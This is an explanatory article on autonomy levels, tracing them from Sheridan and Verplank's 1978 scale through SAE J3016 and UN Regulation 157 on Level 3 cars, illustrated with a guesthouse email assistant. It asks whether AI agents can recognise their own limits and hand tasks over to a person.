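# Levels of autonomy for AI agents, and whether current agents fit them

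## What an autonomy level measures, and the first scales (1978 to 2000)

An autonomy level is a number or short name for how much of a task a machine does and decides without a person. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew up the first well-known set in 1978, with ten levels for underwater robots. The car industry later adopted six levels for automated driving, and researchers have since written scales for AI agents, including the six levels, L0 to L5, that the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky proposed in 2025. A claim from February 2026 is that current agents belong at L2 on Mirsky's scale because they cannot tell when a task is beyond them. Judging that claim requires evidence about agents and a clear understanding of what the level measures, which people were debating long before language models existed.

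### The basic terms

Suppose a guesthouse keeper gets sixty emails a day (bookings, invoices, complaints, newsletters) and wants a computer to handle some of them. Any part of the work that the computer takes over is automation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. A spam filter fits this definition, and so does an assistant that reads, answers and files every email.

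Capability is how well the assistant does the work, whoever supervises it, while autonomy is how far it acts and decides without its supervisor. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) calls much the same idea decision autonomy, the ability of an AI system to implement decisions without human oversight.

A system can be very capable and still have little autonomy. The keeper might buy an assistant that writes better replies than she does, in four languages, but set it to send nothing until she has read it. The out-of-office message she switches on every August is far less capable but more autonomous, since it sends the same sentence to guests, banks and newsletters without anyone checking. In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Sanchis (2007) cites an influential definition of an autonomous agent as a system that acts without direct intervention by others and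 controls its own actions and internal state. A thermostat meets this definition, and so does xbiff, a small program that only shows when mail has arrived.

Part of the trouble is that the word "autonomy" is ambiguous. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two everyday senses: self-sufficiency, which is managing without outside help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. Its example of self-sufficiency is a Roomba, which vacuums a room unassisted. The Mars Rover had little self-directedness, however much it could do, because NASA's engineers kept it under tight control. Self-sufficiency is close to capability as defined above, and self-directedness is close to autonomy.

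The assistant that the keeper would buy today is probably a language-model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. When connected to tools and memory, it can also plan and take actions over many steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory, schedule and permission checks, and a good part of an agent's autonomy depends on it rather than on the model. Cihon and colleagues looked at AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which one setting changes how often an agent turns to a person without changing the model's abilities. With "always", the agent seeks human input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it gets a command to stop, and with "never", it does not wait for anyone.

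They then scored ten AutoGen applications by reading the code, without running them, and put seven in the group whose agents never consult the user. That figure needs careful interpretation because an application can have one agent that talks to the user and several others that work unsupervised.

The assistant will eventually receive a message it should not answer, such as a letter from a guest's lawyer about a fall on the stairs. If it passes the letter to the keeper and waits, that is a handover, a transfer of control from the machine to a person at the machine's request. Fallback is the wider term for what happens, and who acts, when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. For example, the keeper might check the inbox every evening, or nobody might. To hand over at the right moment, the assistant needs a self-model, a usable representation of what it can and cannot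 do. An assistant that writes excellent letters but lacks a self-model might reply to the lawyer itself. The term self-model describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness.

A handover also requires someone who is able to take over. Bainbridge (1983), writing about process plants, noted the irony that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and want to remove her, yet still count on an operator to step in when conditions become abnormal. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the resulting jobs as having very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. A keeper who has approved several thousand good drafts in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

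### Kinds and ranks

A number can label a kind or give a rank. If the keeper sorts her mail into bookings, invoices, complaints and newsletters and numbers the folders 1 to 4, she is using a nominal scale, because the numbers only label kinds of mail. Marking messages as low (1), normal (2) or urgent (3) gives her an ordinal scale, where the order also matters. The step from low to normal need not be as big as the step from normal to urgent, so an average urgency of 2.3 has no clear meaning, whereas an average waiting time of 2.3 hours does.

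Much of the later disagreement over autonomy levels is about whether the levels form a ranking or only label different arrangements. A ranking makes it meaningful to say that an agent has reached level 3, or to require that it stay below level 4. If the levels are only labels, an agent can switch between them without moving up or down.

Some people go further and do arithmetic with the levels. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, and average the scores, with 1.5 as a threshold. Averaging assumes that the steps within each dimension are equal and that all twelve dimensions carry equal weight. These assumptions do no harm here, because the average never changes an agent's risk tier. A single 3 already puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and a highest score of 2 puts it in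 the medium tier.

### Ten levels for underwater work

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, is about remotely controlled undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. It was not an attempt to rank machines in general. Divers were then reaching the limits of depth and safety, and many undersea jobs were different every time, which ruled out fixed automation. Sheridan and Verplank also wrote, as Johnson and colleagues point out, that neither the devices nor the understanding existed to build a robot that could do such jobs alone. They recommended supervisory control, in which the computer decides and acts by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person watches, steps in where necessary and gives new orders.

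An arm in the same laboratory shows the scale of these tasks. The operator could move it to a nut on a bolt and store a short program to grasp the nut, turn it half a circle, and pull. If the force on the arm then exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated. Otherwise, the nut was free and control returned to the operator.

The ten levels are ways of dividing one decision in such work between a person and a computer. The wording below for the lowest four follows paraphrases of the 1978 version in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) and workshop slides by Dawes (2020). The right-hand column applies the list to the guesthouse.

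| Level | What the computer does | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided; then it carries out the decision | Sends the reply that the keeper wrote |
| 2 | Works out the options | Lists possible replies: accept, decline, offer other dates |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Gives the same list with "offer other dates" marked |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not perform | Drafts one reply, which she sends or ignores |
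| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the person approves | Sends the draft once she clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | Sends the draft in an hour unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Sends, and reports every message sent |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Sends, and keeps a log that she can ask for |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Sends, and reports what it selects for her attention |
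| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Answers whatever it decides to answer; she has no say |

From level 1 to level 4, the computer gradually takes over the work of choosing, but the person still performs the action or orders it. At level 5 the computer also acts, once the person approves. The step from 5 to 6 may be the largest on the list, because at level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the person objects. A sleeping keeper would therefore hold up every message at level 5 but none at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how the computer reports what it did. At level 10 the person has no part.

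If the ten levels measure any single quantity, it is how much say the person keeps, and by that measure they are ranked, though the steps are very unequal. Johnson and colleagues dispute even that ranking. They observe that fetching the options seems a lesser function than selecting one, but if the computer can filter the options and the person has no other way to find out what they were, it is far from clear who holds the power. An assistant that shows the keeper three of the sixty messages and lets her decide freely about those three would sit near the bottom of the table. Yet it would be hard to argue that it influences her day less than an assistant that answers newsletters unasked and reports each answer.

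The meaning of each level number also varies between versions of the scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the list, and most later writers copy their version. In it, the computer offers no assistance at level 1, a complete set of alternatives at level 2, a narrowed selection at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, words the list differently: at level 2 the person asks for options, and at level 3 the computer offers them unasked. An assistant that lists the options and recommends one is therefore at level 3 in one version and level 4 in another, though all the versions are attributed to Sheridan and Verplank. Designers also don't always use the full range. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*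 (2025), which covers software for exploring data through charts, found only five of the ten levels, the highest being the one at which the system acts and then informs the user.

The shortened list also dropped two things that matter for agents, one of which is the unit that a level applies to. The title of the 1978 table restricts it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one reply or one turn of the nut. Later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and whole jobs, where they are much harder to interpret because a machine's autonomy depends on how the task is divided. Johnson and colleagues remark that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. An example is the part of a mail program that fetches new messages every five minutes. Cihon and colleagues had the same difficulty with their agents. They left open whether an agent that asks for approval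 after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several ways to find some information. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published descriptions.

The list also leaves out the person's side of the exchange. The original three-page table set the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows between them. These functions were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling what happened. Only the human could request and the computer could only tell, so even the full table had no way for the computer to ask the person for help. A designer or operator decides who does what, and the computer works within that division. The list has no row for the handover that the keeper would want when the lawyer's letter arrives.

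### Four functions in place of one line

Some designers found a single scale inadequate well before 2000. *Automation in the Cockpit* (1984) uses a grid that crosses three arrangements (pilot only, blended, computer only) with three types of goal (mission, functional, task). The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) gave a practical reason to distinguish between the parts of a task. People shared a simulated control task with a computer in various ways, and the automation sometimes failed. They benefited most when the computer carried out decisions, as long as it worked. When it failed, they found it harder to recover because they hadn't been doing that part of the job.

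Parasuraman and colleagues developed this idea into a general model that divides what a system does into four functions, each with its own range from fully manual to fully automatic. The first is acquiring information, which for email means collecting the messages, the attachments and the state of the booking calendar. The second is analysing that information to work out what a message is about and how urgent it is. The third is deciding what to do, and the fourth is acting, which means sending, filing or paying. The ten levels fit deciding and acting best, since nearly all of them describe how an action is chosen or carried out.

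One assistant reads the keeper's whole inbox and drafts replies, which she sends herself. Another handles only invoices. The keeper finds the invoices, checks the amounts and forwards them. The assistant then decides which to pay and on which day, pays them, and reports each payment.

| Function | Drafting assistant | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: reads all mail and the calendar | Low: sees only what she forwards |
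| Analysing it | High: sorts, summarises and marks urgent messages | Low: she has checked the amounts |
| Deciding | Middle: proposes one reply | High: chooses what to pay and when |
| Acting | Low: she presses "send" | High: pays, then reports |

On the 1978 list, the drafting assistant is at level 4 and the invoice assistant is at level 7. The invoice assistant is indeed more autonomous in deciding and acting, but the single number doesn't show where things go wrong. If the invoice assistant pays a bill twice, the keeper learns of it from the report. If the drafting assistant files a complaint among the newsletters, she may never learn about it, even though nothing is sent without her consent.

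Four scores also make systems harder to rank. One system clearly ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on all four functions and higher on at least one. Neither the drafting assistant nor the invoice assistant ranks above the other by that test, so giving each a single score would require someone to decide which functions count most. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and did not ask them for a single score. Designers would judge each choice first by its effect on the people who work with the system, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. By those criteria, the keeper might well let the assistant answer newsletters by itself but still insist on writing to lawyers personally.

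The four stages have not satisfied critics of the levels. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) mentions them as a refinement but objects to the underlying assumption that the person must lose whatever the computer gains. It argues that a good design can combine high automation with high human control. The keeper could let her assistant answer fifty routine messages a day while she controls the list of senders it may answer, can watch what it is doing live, and has ten minutes to recall anything it sends. Johnson and colleagues add that splitting the task in four still leaves out how the parts depend on one another. To judge a draft before approving it, the keeper has to know why the assistant chose that reply and how confident it is, but a score for each function does not show whether she can find out.

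## How cars got six levels (2012 to 2021)

The 1978 list did not cover handovers, or what happens if the person does not respond. Both matter in a car, because a driver who has been reading on the motorway needs a few seconds to look up and work out what is going on, and at 120 km/h the car covers about 100 metres in three seconds. German researchers included both cases in a scale they wrote while working on a question about traffic law.

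### From German traffic law to SAE J3016

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) set up a project group to find out how existing law applied to cars that do some of the driving, including whether a driver could look away from the road and who would be liable for a crash. The answers depend on what the driver still has to do, so the group first described several degrees of automation by the tasks each leaves to the driver. BASt's *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* came out in 2012, and an English translation followed in 2013.

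*Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, distinguishes five degrees of automation. In "driver only", the driver does everything. In "assisted", the system either steers or controls the speed, and in "partial automation" it does both while the driver watches it constantly. Under "high automation", the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system prompts her. Under "full automation", the system also prompts her to take over, but stops the car if she does not respond.

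The group illustrated the last three degrees with three fictional systems: a motorway assistant, a motorway chauffeur and a motorway pilot. Even the assistant would have broken the international regulation on steering systems at the time, which required automatic steering to switch off once a car exceeded a limit of 10 km/h by more than 20 per cent.

The table has the same line for high and full automation: "All system limits are recognised by the system." This made a system's ability to recognise its own limits part of what defines a level. A highly automated car must recognise when it is reaching its limits, although it cannot always get itself to safety.

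In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own scale, with five levels numbered 0 to 4, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. At NHTSA Level 3, the driver had to be available to take control occasionally, with a comfortable transition time. NHTSA gave the Google car as an example. At NHTSA Level 4, the car drove the whole trip and nobody was expected to take control. The agency was still using "Level 4" in that sense in its *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016*.

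SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, had already published a competing scale in January 2014, in the first edition of its standard J3016. Its committee largely adopted the German degrees, numbered them and added a sixth for cars that can drive anywhere. The names moved up a level to make room, so BASt's "full automation" became SAE Level 4, "high driving automation", and BASt's "high automation" became SAE Level 3, "conditional driving automation". The German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* lists the SAE levels but still calls Level 3 "high automation". The US Department of Transportation adopted the six SAE levels for its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

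SAE International published the first edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, in 2014. It fully defined only the upper three levels and described the others as points of reference. The 2016 edition clarified the distinctions among Levels 0 to 2 and kept the names and numbers. The 2018 edition incorporated lessons from research projects in Europe and the United States. For the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, the committee worked with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and added terms for people who help a car from a distance. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), Eley, King and colleagues trace how the subject widened over these ten years from technical vocabulary to human roles, and then to fleets and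 remote assistance centres.

The latest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dated 20 September 2026, keeps the numbers 0 to 5 from the 2021 edition but replaces the short names in the summary with plainer descriptions. SAE Level 4, for example, is now described as automated driving under defined conditions in which no human has to drive to mitigate risk. The document warns that these descriptions are not the definitions and states that it is not a safety standard.

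### What driving consists of

The 2021 edition bases its levels on the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination, route or departure time. The user makes those choices even at SAE Level 5, though the operator of a taxi fleet may automate some of them. So no SAE level corresponds to level 10 of the 1978 list, where the computer ignores the person. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands rather than govern themselves.

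Watching and responding together are called "object and event detection and response". If a dog runs into the road, this includes detecting something there, recognising it as a dog, preparing to brake and braking.

To count as driving automation, a system has to perform its part of the driving task on a sustained basis, which means responding to events and continuing to operate between them. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control holds a set speed without responding to the car in front. A car with only these two features is therefore at SAE Level 0, even if the emergency braking prevents crashes.

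Each level applies to a single feature, such as keeping the car in its lane on a motorway or parking it in a garage, rather than to the whole car. Each feature below SAE Level 5 also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include road type, weather, speed, time of day and visible lane markings. One example in the standard is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions have to hold at once, so at dusk that vehicle is outside its domain even if it is on the base and driving below 25 mph.

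When the system fails or the car leaves its domain, the fallback may be for a person to continue driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The typical example is stopping on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on, but stopping in the lane can also qualify when it is the best available option.

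The last term, fallback-ready user, means the person SAE Level 3 relies on. She must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive to an alert, but she doesn't have to monitor anything. SAE International explains the difference between being receptive and monitoring with the example of a ringing telephone, which people notice without having watched it.

### Five questions, six levels

The committee sorts features by five yes-or-no questions:

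1. Does the system either steer or control the speed?
2. Does it do both at once?
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does a limited domain restrict it?

There are only six levels because each question is asked only if the answer to the previous one was yes. Five independent yes-or-no questions would allow 32 combinations. A "no" to the first, second, third or fourth question gives SAE Level 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively. For the fifth question, "yes" gives SAE Level 4 and "no" gives SAE Level 5.

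| SAE Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
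| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" here means that an SAE Level 5 car can go wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm and still be Level 5. A car that could drive on every road in the United States would still qualify if its maker kept it out of Canada for legal reasons.

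The fixed order of the questions keeps the scale compact but leaves out some arrangements. For example, the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues could describe a car that monitors the road very well and warns its driver of every hazard but never takes control. The SAE committee excludes warning systems from its classification, so a car with nothing else stays at SAE Level 0.

### One journey at four levels

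Suppose the guesthouse keeper drives for an hour along a motorway to fetch guests from the airport. A ladder falls off the lorry in front of her. Later, she reaches several kilometres of roadworks without clear lane markings, and finally she has to take her exit. Her car has a feature whose domain is motorways in fair weather with visible lane markings.

An SAE Level 1 feature, such as adaptive cruise control, keeps her distance from the lorry while she steers. She has to notice and avoid the ladder herself. She also has to watch the feature, since it may fail to hold the gap in a curve and she would then have to brake.

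At SAE Level 2, the car also steers, and she may not need to use her hands or feet for half an hour. She is still the driver because the system can recognise only some of what happens on a road, and it might not brake for the ladder. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, put General Motors' Super Cruise at this level in a 2021 interview with Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's magazines. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so it uses a camera to check that they are paying attention and turns itself off if they are not.

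With an SAE Level 3 feature, she can answer her email. The car has to deal with the ladder alone because there is no time to involve her. In the roadworks, it can handle a short stretch without markings by following the car ahead or using a digital map. If the markings stay missing, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts the phone away and takes the wheel. It issues another request before the exit, where the domain ends.

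At SAE Level 4, a woman traveling to the airport can sleep while the car drives. The car alerts her before the exit because someone has to drive the rest of the way. If she doesn't wake up, it pulls over and stops by itself, so safety doesn't depend on her response.

### What SAE Level 3 requires

SAE Level 3 depends more than any other level on good communication between the car and the person. The system has to detect when it is about to leave its domain or when part of it has failed. It then has to alert the user early enough for her to respond, and keep driving in the meantime. If a radar sensor fails, for example, the car slows down and continues for several seconds while she takes over. The standard requires "sufficient time" but doesn't set a number of seconds.

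An SAE Level 2 feature doesn't have to detect when it has reached its limits, because the driver is supposed to be watching. At SAE Level 3, the system becomes responsible for detecting this instead of the driver. A car that drove very well but gave no reliable warning of its limits would still need a supervising driver, so its makers could not properly offer it as SAE Level 3.

A car needs only a narrow model of itself to detect when it is leaving its domain. Engineers list the domain's conditions beforehand, and the car compares its surroundings with the list and checks its own parts. It does not have to assess how well it drives in general. It still needs some judgement because conditions change gradually. For example, it has to determine whether faded lane markings are a brief problem or the end of its domain. An email assistant has no comparable list unless somebody writes down which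 messages it may handle, and it is harder to detect whether a letter has legal consequences than whether it is raining.

The system also doesn't have to detect every fault. If a tyre bursts, the user will feel the car pull to one side, and SAE International expects her to take over even if no alert comes. The same applies if a suspension part breaks, even though she has not been watching the road. She doesn't have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, because that doesn't affect the system's driving.

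Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that handing over in the middle of an emergency would make no sense. The car has to get through any safety-critical and time-critical situation before turning control over to the user. She added that German law already contained this rule.

Some cars have a separate function that stops them in their lane and turns on the hazard lights if the user never responds. The committee calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it when assigning a level. An SAE Level 3 feature may also pull over by itself when there is a free hard shoulder. It remains at SAE Level 3 because it can't do so in some places, such as a bridge without a shoulder. To reach SAE Level 4, the system must be able to perform the fallback whenever it is needed in the conditions it was designed for.

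This rule also determines what counts as asking for help. An SAE Level 4 car might contact a person after stopping in front of an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looking through its cameras might tell it that the object is an empty bag. The car stays at SAE Level 4 because it does the driving itself and has already stopped safely. Wendling gave the example of a double-parked vehicle blocking the lane, which a driverless car can pass only by crossing the double yellow line. If a person in the control centre sends instructions and the car carries them out, it is at SAE Level 4. If the person steers it past with a joystick, Wendling would put it at SAE Level 3. The written standard is a little more lenient, since it allows a remote driver to bring a broken-down SAE Level 4 vehicle back to its yard after it has parked itself.

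The two levels also differ in how quickly the user can get control back. An SAE Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user requests it, because she may have noticed a fault that the system missed. A Level 4 system may delay. In a tight curve, it can wait until her steering shows that she is fully engaged, and in a high-speed convoy with small gaps, it can first move the car out of the convoy.

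### Levels follow design

All these requirements describe what manufacturers design a feature to do. "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", a section of the 2021 edition, says that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level using what it knows from design and testing, and users can learn from it which role to expect.

Poor performance does not automatically change a feature's level or a person's role. In SAE International's example, a feature designed for SAE Level 5 remains at SAE Level 5 when it meets a road it cannot handle. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of an SAE Level 3 car is likewise still its fallback-ready user, despite being unable to take over. A prototype designed for SAE Level 4 does not drop to SAE Level 2 because the company puts a test driver in it to supervise. The September 2026 edition still defines roles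 by design, not by actual performance.

A buyer therefore learns little about how well a car drives from its level. One SAE Level 2 feature may keep the car in the centre of its lane for hours while another lets it wander. The committee describes its work as a convention that imposes no requirements. It accepts that a supposed SAE Level 4 feature is at SAE Level 3 if it sometimes needs a remote person for the fallback, but not that this shows the feature is unsafe.

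The rule leaves manufacturers a good deal of freedom, and J3016 has no examiner to check their claims. But Wendling said that a company that advertised SAE Level 3 but sold a feature that needs constant attention would face serious liability, and that its competitors would probably expose it.

For agents, the rule separates faulty handovers from a design that leaves all the checking to the owner. An agent that is supposed to recognise the lawyer's letter and hand it over, but sometimes misses it, would be a faulty Level 3 system in SAE terms. If nobody built the agent to recognise its limits and its owner is supposed to check everything, it corresponds to SAE Level 2, even if it seldom makes a mistake. Evidence of failures isn't enough to tell the two apart without knowing what the makers designed the agent to do and what they told its users.

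### Six labels that everyone ranks

The next section of the 2021 text calls the levels "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal". The numbers are supposed to label kinds of automation, and they do not imply that SAE Level 4 is better than SAE Level 2, more sophisticated or later to arrive. For example, some airport shuttles have run without drivers on enclosed tracks for decades, which puts them at SAE Level 4, but an SAE Level 3 feature for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology.

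The committee's own wording still suggests a ranking. It calls SAE Levels 1 and 2 the "lower" levels and SAE Levels 3 to 5 the "upper" ones, and it says that the SAE Level 5 car on the impossible road is not "demoted". An early summary sheet, SAE International's *Automated driving*, described a "step-wise progression through the levels". The five questions also put the levels in order, because the system at each level does everything that it does at the level below and something more, or does it in a wider domain. So the levels do rank features by how much of the driving their makers have given to the system. The committee is right that they don't rank quality or technical difficulty, although many people read the numbers that way.

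Even the ranking by role is incomplete, because it includes little about where a feature works. SAE International acknowledges that role and domain are separate dimensions and that the scale collapses them into one for simplicity. A proper description gives both, for example "SAE Level 4, valet parking in a garage" or "SAE Level 2, motorways". The parking feature has the larger role and the motorway feature arguably has the harder domain, so neither is simply ahead. If the keeper's car had both, plus an SAE Level 3 feature for traffic jams, it could pass through four levels on one trip to the airport with no change in its capabilities.

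The committee also rules out fractional levels. Suppliers advertise "Level 2-Plus" for features that do more than most at SAE Level 2, but Wendling told Brooke and Visnic in an interview that there are no in-betweens. The levels are defined by the roles of the driver and the car, and a driver who learns that her car is at 2.5 still doesn't know whether she may look away from the road.

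## What happened to the level at which the car asks for help (2012 to 2026)

At SAE Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks her to take over, but J3016 does not specify how many seconds she then gets. Authorities that wanted to approve such cars for public roads needed a more exact rule, and in 2020 they agreed on an international regulation, No. 157. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

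The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. The first version limited them to 60 km/h. The United Nations' amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. Unlike J3016, the regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate, partly through track tests, to a testing body that their systems comply.

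### Ten seconds to respond

Suppose the guesthouse keeper drives to the airport again in a car with an approved system, and wants to answer her email on the way. The system switches on only if she is in the driver's seat with her belt fastened. The road must have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and be closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The car must also have checked itself and found no fault that affects safe operation.

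While she types, the car monitors her for signs that she could take over, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or a touch on the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it warns her, and within 15 seconds of starting the warning it asks her to take over. So she may read but not sleep. If she nods off, up to 30 seconds can pass before the car detects it, up to 15 more before it asks her to take over and normally at least 10 more before it begins to stop, so it could drive for most of a minute with nobody able to take over.

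Other requests concern the road or the car. If the car knows of an event in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never answers. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings are unplanned events, and the car must ask as soon as it detects them. It must also ask immediately when it detects a fault that stops it from meeting the regulation.

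The list of unplanned events also includes a load falling from a lorry, so the ladder from the earlier journey would trigger a request. The car still has to brake or swerve on its own to avoid the ladder, and it may keep control until the danger has passed.

The car makes the request with a visual signal and a sound, a vibration or both. Any film on the car's own screen stops at once. Within four seconds, the car has to make the request more insistent and add a signal the driver can feel. A reporter for Good Morning America who tried Mercedes-Benz's system described flashing red lights, beeps that grew louder and a tug on the seat belt. The car keeps driving during the request, though it may slow down.

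The driver can end the request by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that she is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned her head towards the driving task. If she does nothing, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" ten seconds after the request started, or immediately if it has a severe fault. It turns on the hazard lights, brakes and stops in its lane, or on the hard shoulder if it can get there. It stays there, and she can't use the system again until she has restarted the engine.

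These rules determine how far ahead the car must know about a planned event. If it keeps its speed *v* for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, it covers

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) that is about 200 metres, and at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) about 520 metres. A digital map can show an exit half a kilometre away. The car may not detect an unplanned event that far ahead, so the regulation makes manufacturers base a system's maximum speed on the range of its forward sensors.

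J3016 makes this kind of stop optional at SAE Level 3, but the regulation requires it. An approved car therefore resembles what the German group called "full automation" in 2012, in that it asks for help and stops if none comes.

### How long people take

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in driving simulators, where a late response hurts nobody. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people travel at 70 mph in a simulated automated car, sometimes with a second task, and the car asked them to resume control in non-emergency situations. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were generally slower when they had a second task. The drivers who took longest may have been able to react faster, since they had no reason to hurry. But a request before a motorway exit isn't urgent either, and a car that allowed ten seconds would sometimes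 have started to stop just as the driver was about to take over.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration and not only as a light. Holding a device such as a phone slowed them down. The rules on signals fit these findings well. The rule on screens fits them less well, because the car has to switch off a film on its own display but cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand.

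Takeover time also measures only how long a driver takes to grasp the wheel or press a pedal, and by then she may still not have noticed a motorcycle on her left. The attention check in Regulation 157 has the same weakness, because a camera can detect where she is looking but not what she has understood.

Carmakers are still studying how drivers react. At General Motors' technical centre in Michigan, hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars inside a simulator while instruments recorded their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress. The Associated Press' *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026) reported in October that GM wants to sell a car in 2028 whose driver may look away from the road.

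### The cars that people could buy

Honda brought the first SAE Level 3 car to market in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system for motorway traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz began selling its own system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. According to Fortune (2024), European customers paid 5,000 to 7,000 euros for three years of use, and Americans paid $2,500 a year. Fortune (2021) reported that BMW had hoped to be ready before Mercedes-Benz but postponed its plans that year because of safety concerns. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 came out in the 7 Series in March 2024 and added 6,000 euros to the price.

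Buyers got systems with narrow domains. BMW's system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. It worked in the dark, which the BMW Group (2023) advertised as a first, but not in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C, according to BMWBlog. Drive Pilot had the same speed limit in Germany until the end of 2024, when the authorities allowed 95 km/h. In the United States it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to about 40 mph. With either system, the keeper could have answered her email in a traffic jam, but she would have had to drive on an open motorway.

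Both manufacturers have since withdrawn the option. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reported that Mercedes-Benz had dropped Drive Pilot for the time being. BMW removed Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series that spring. It told the German press that customers benefited little from the system and that demand was low, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make SAE Level 3 profitable. An overview by S&P Global (2026) adds that the BMW system often switched itself off and that Stellantis had shelved a similar programme in 2025.

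Mercedes-Benz gave WardsAuto two reasons for its decision in the United States: the value to customers and the difficulty of getting approval state by state. The consultancy TechInsights doubted that money explained everything at BMW, and its report *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) called the handover problem "managed rather than solved". That is a judgement about the design, and the carmakers did not blame failed takeovers. Their withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that drivers cannot take over safely, and better evidence that a car that can reliably ask for help is very expensive and, so far, usable in only a few conditions.

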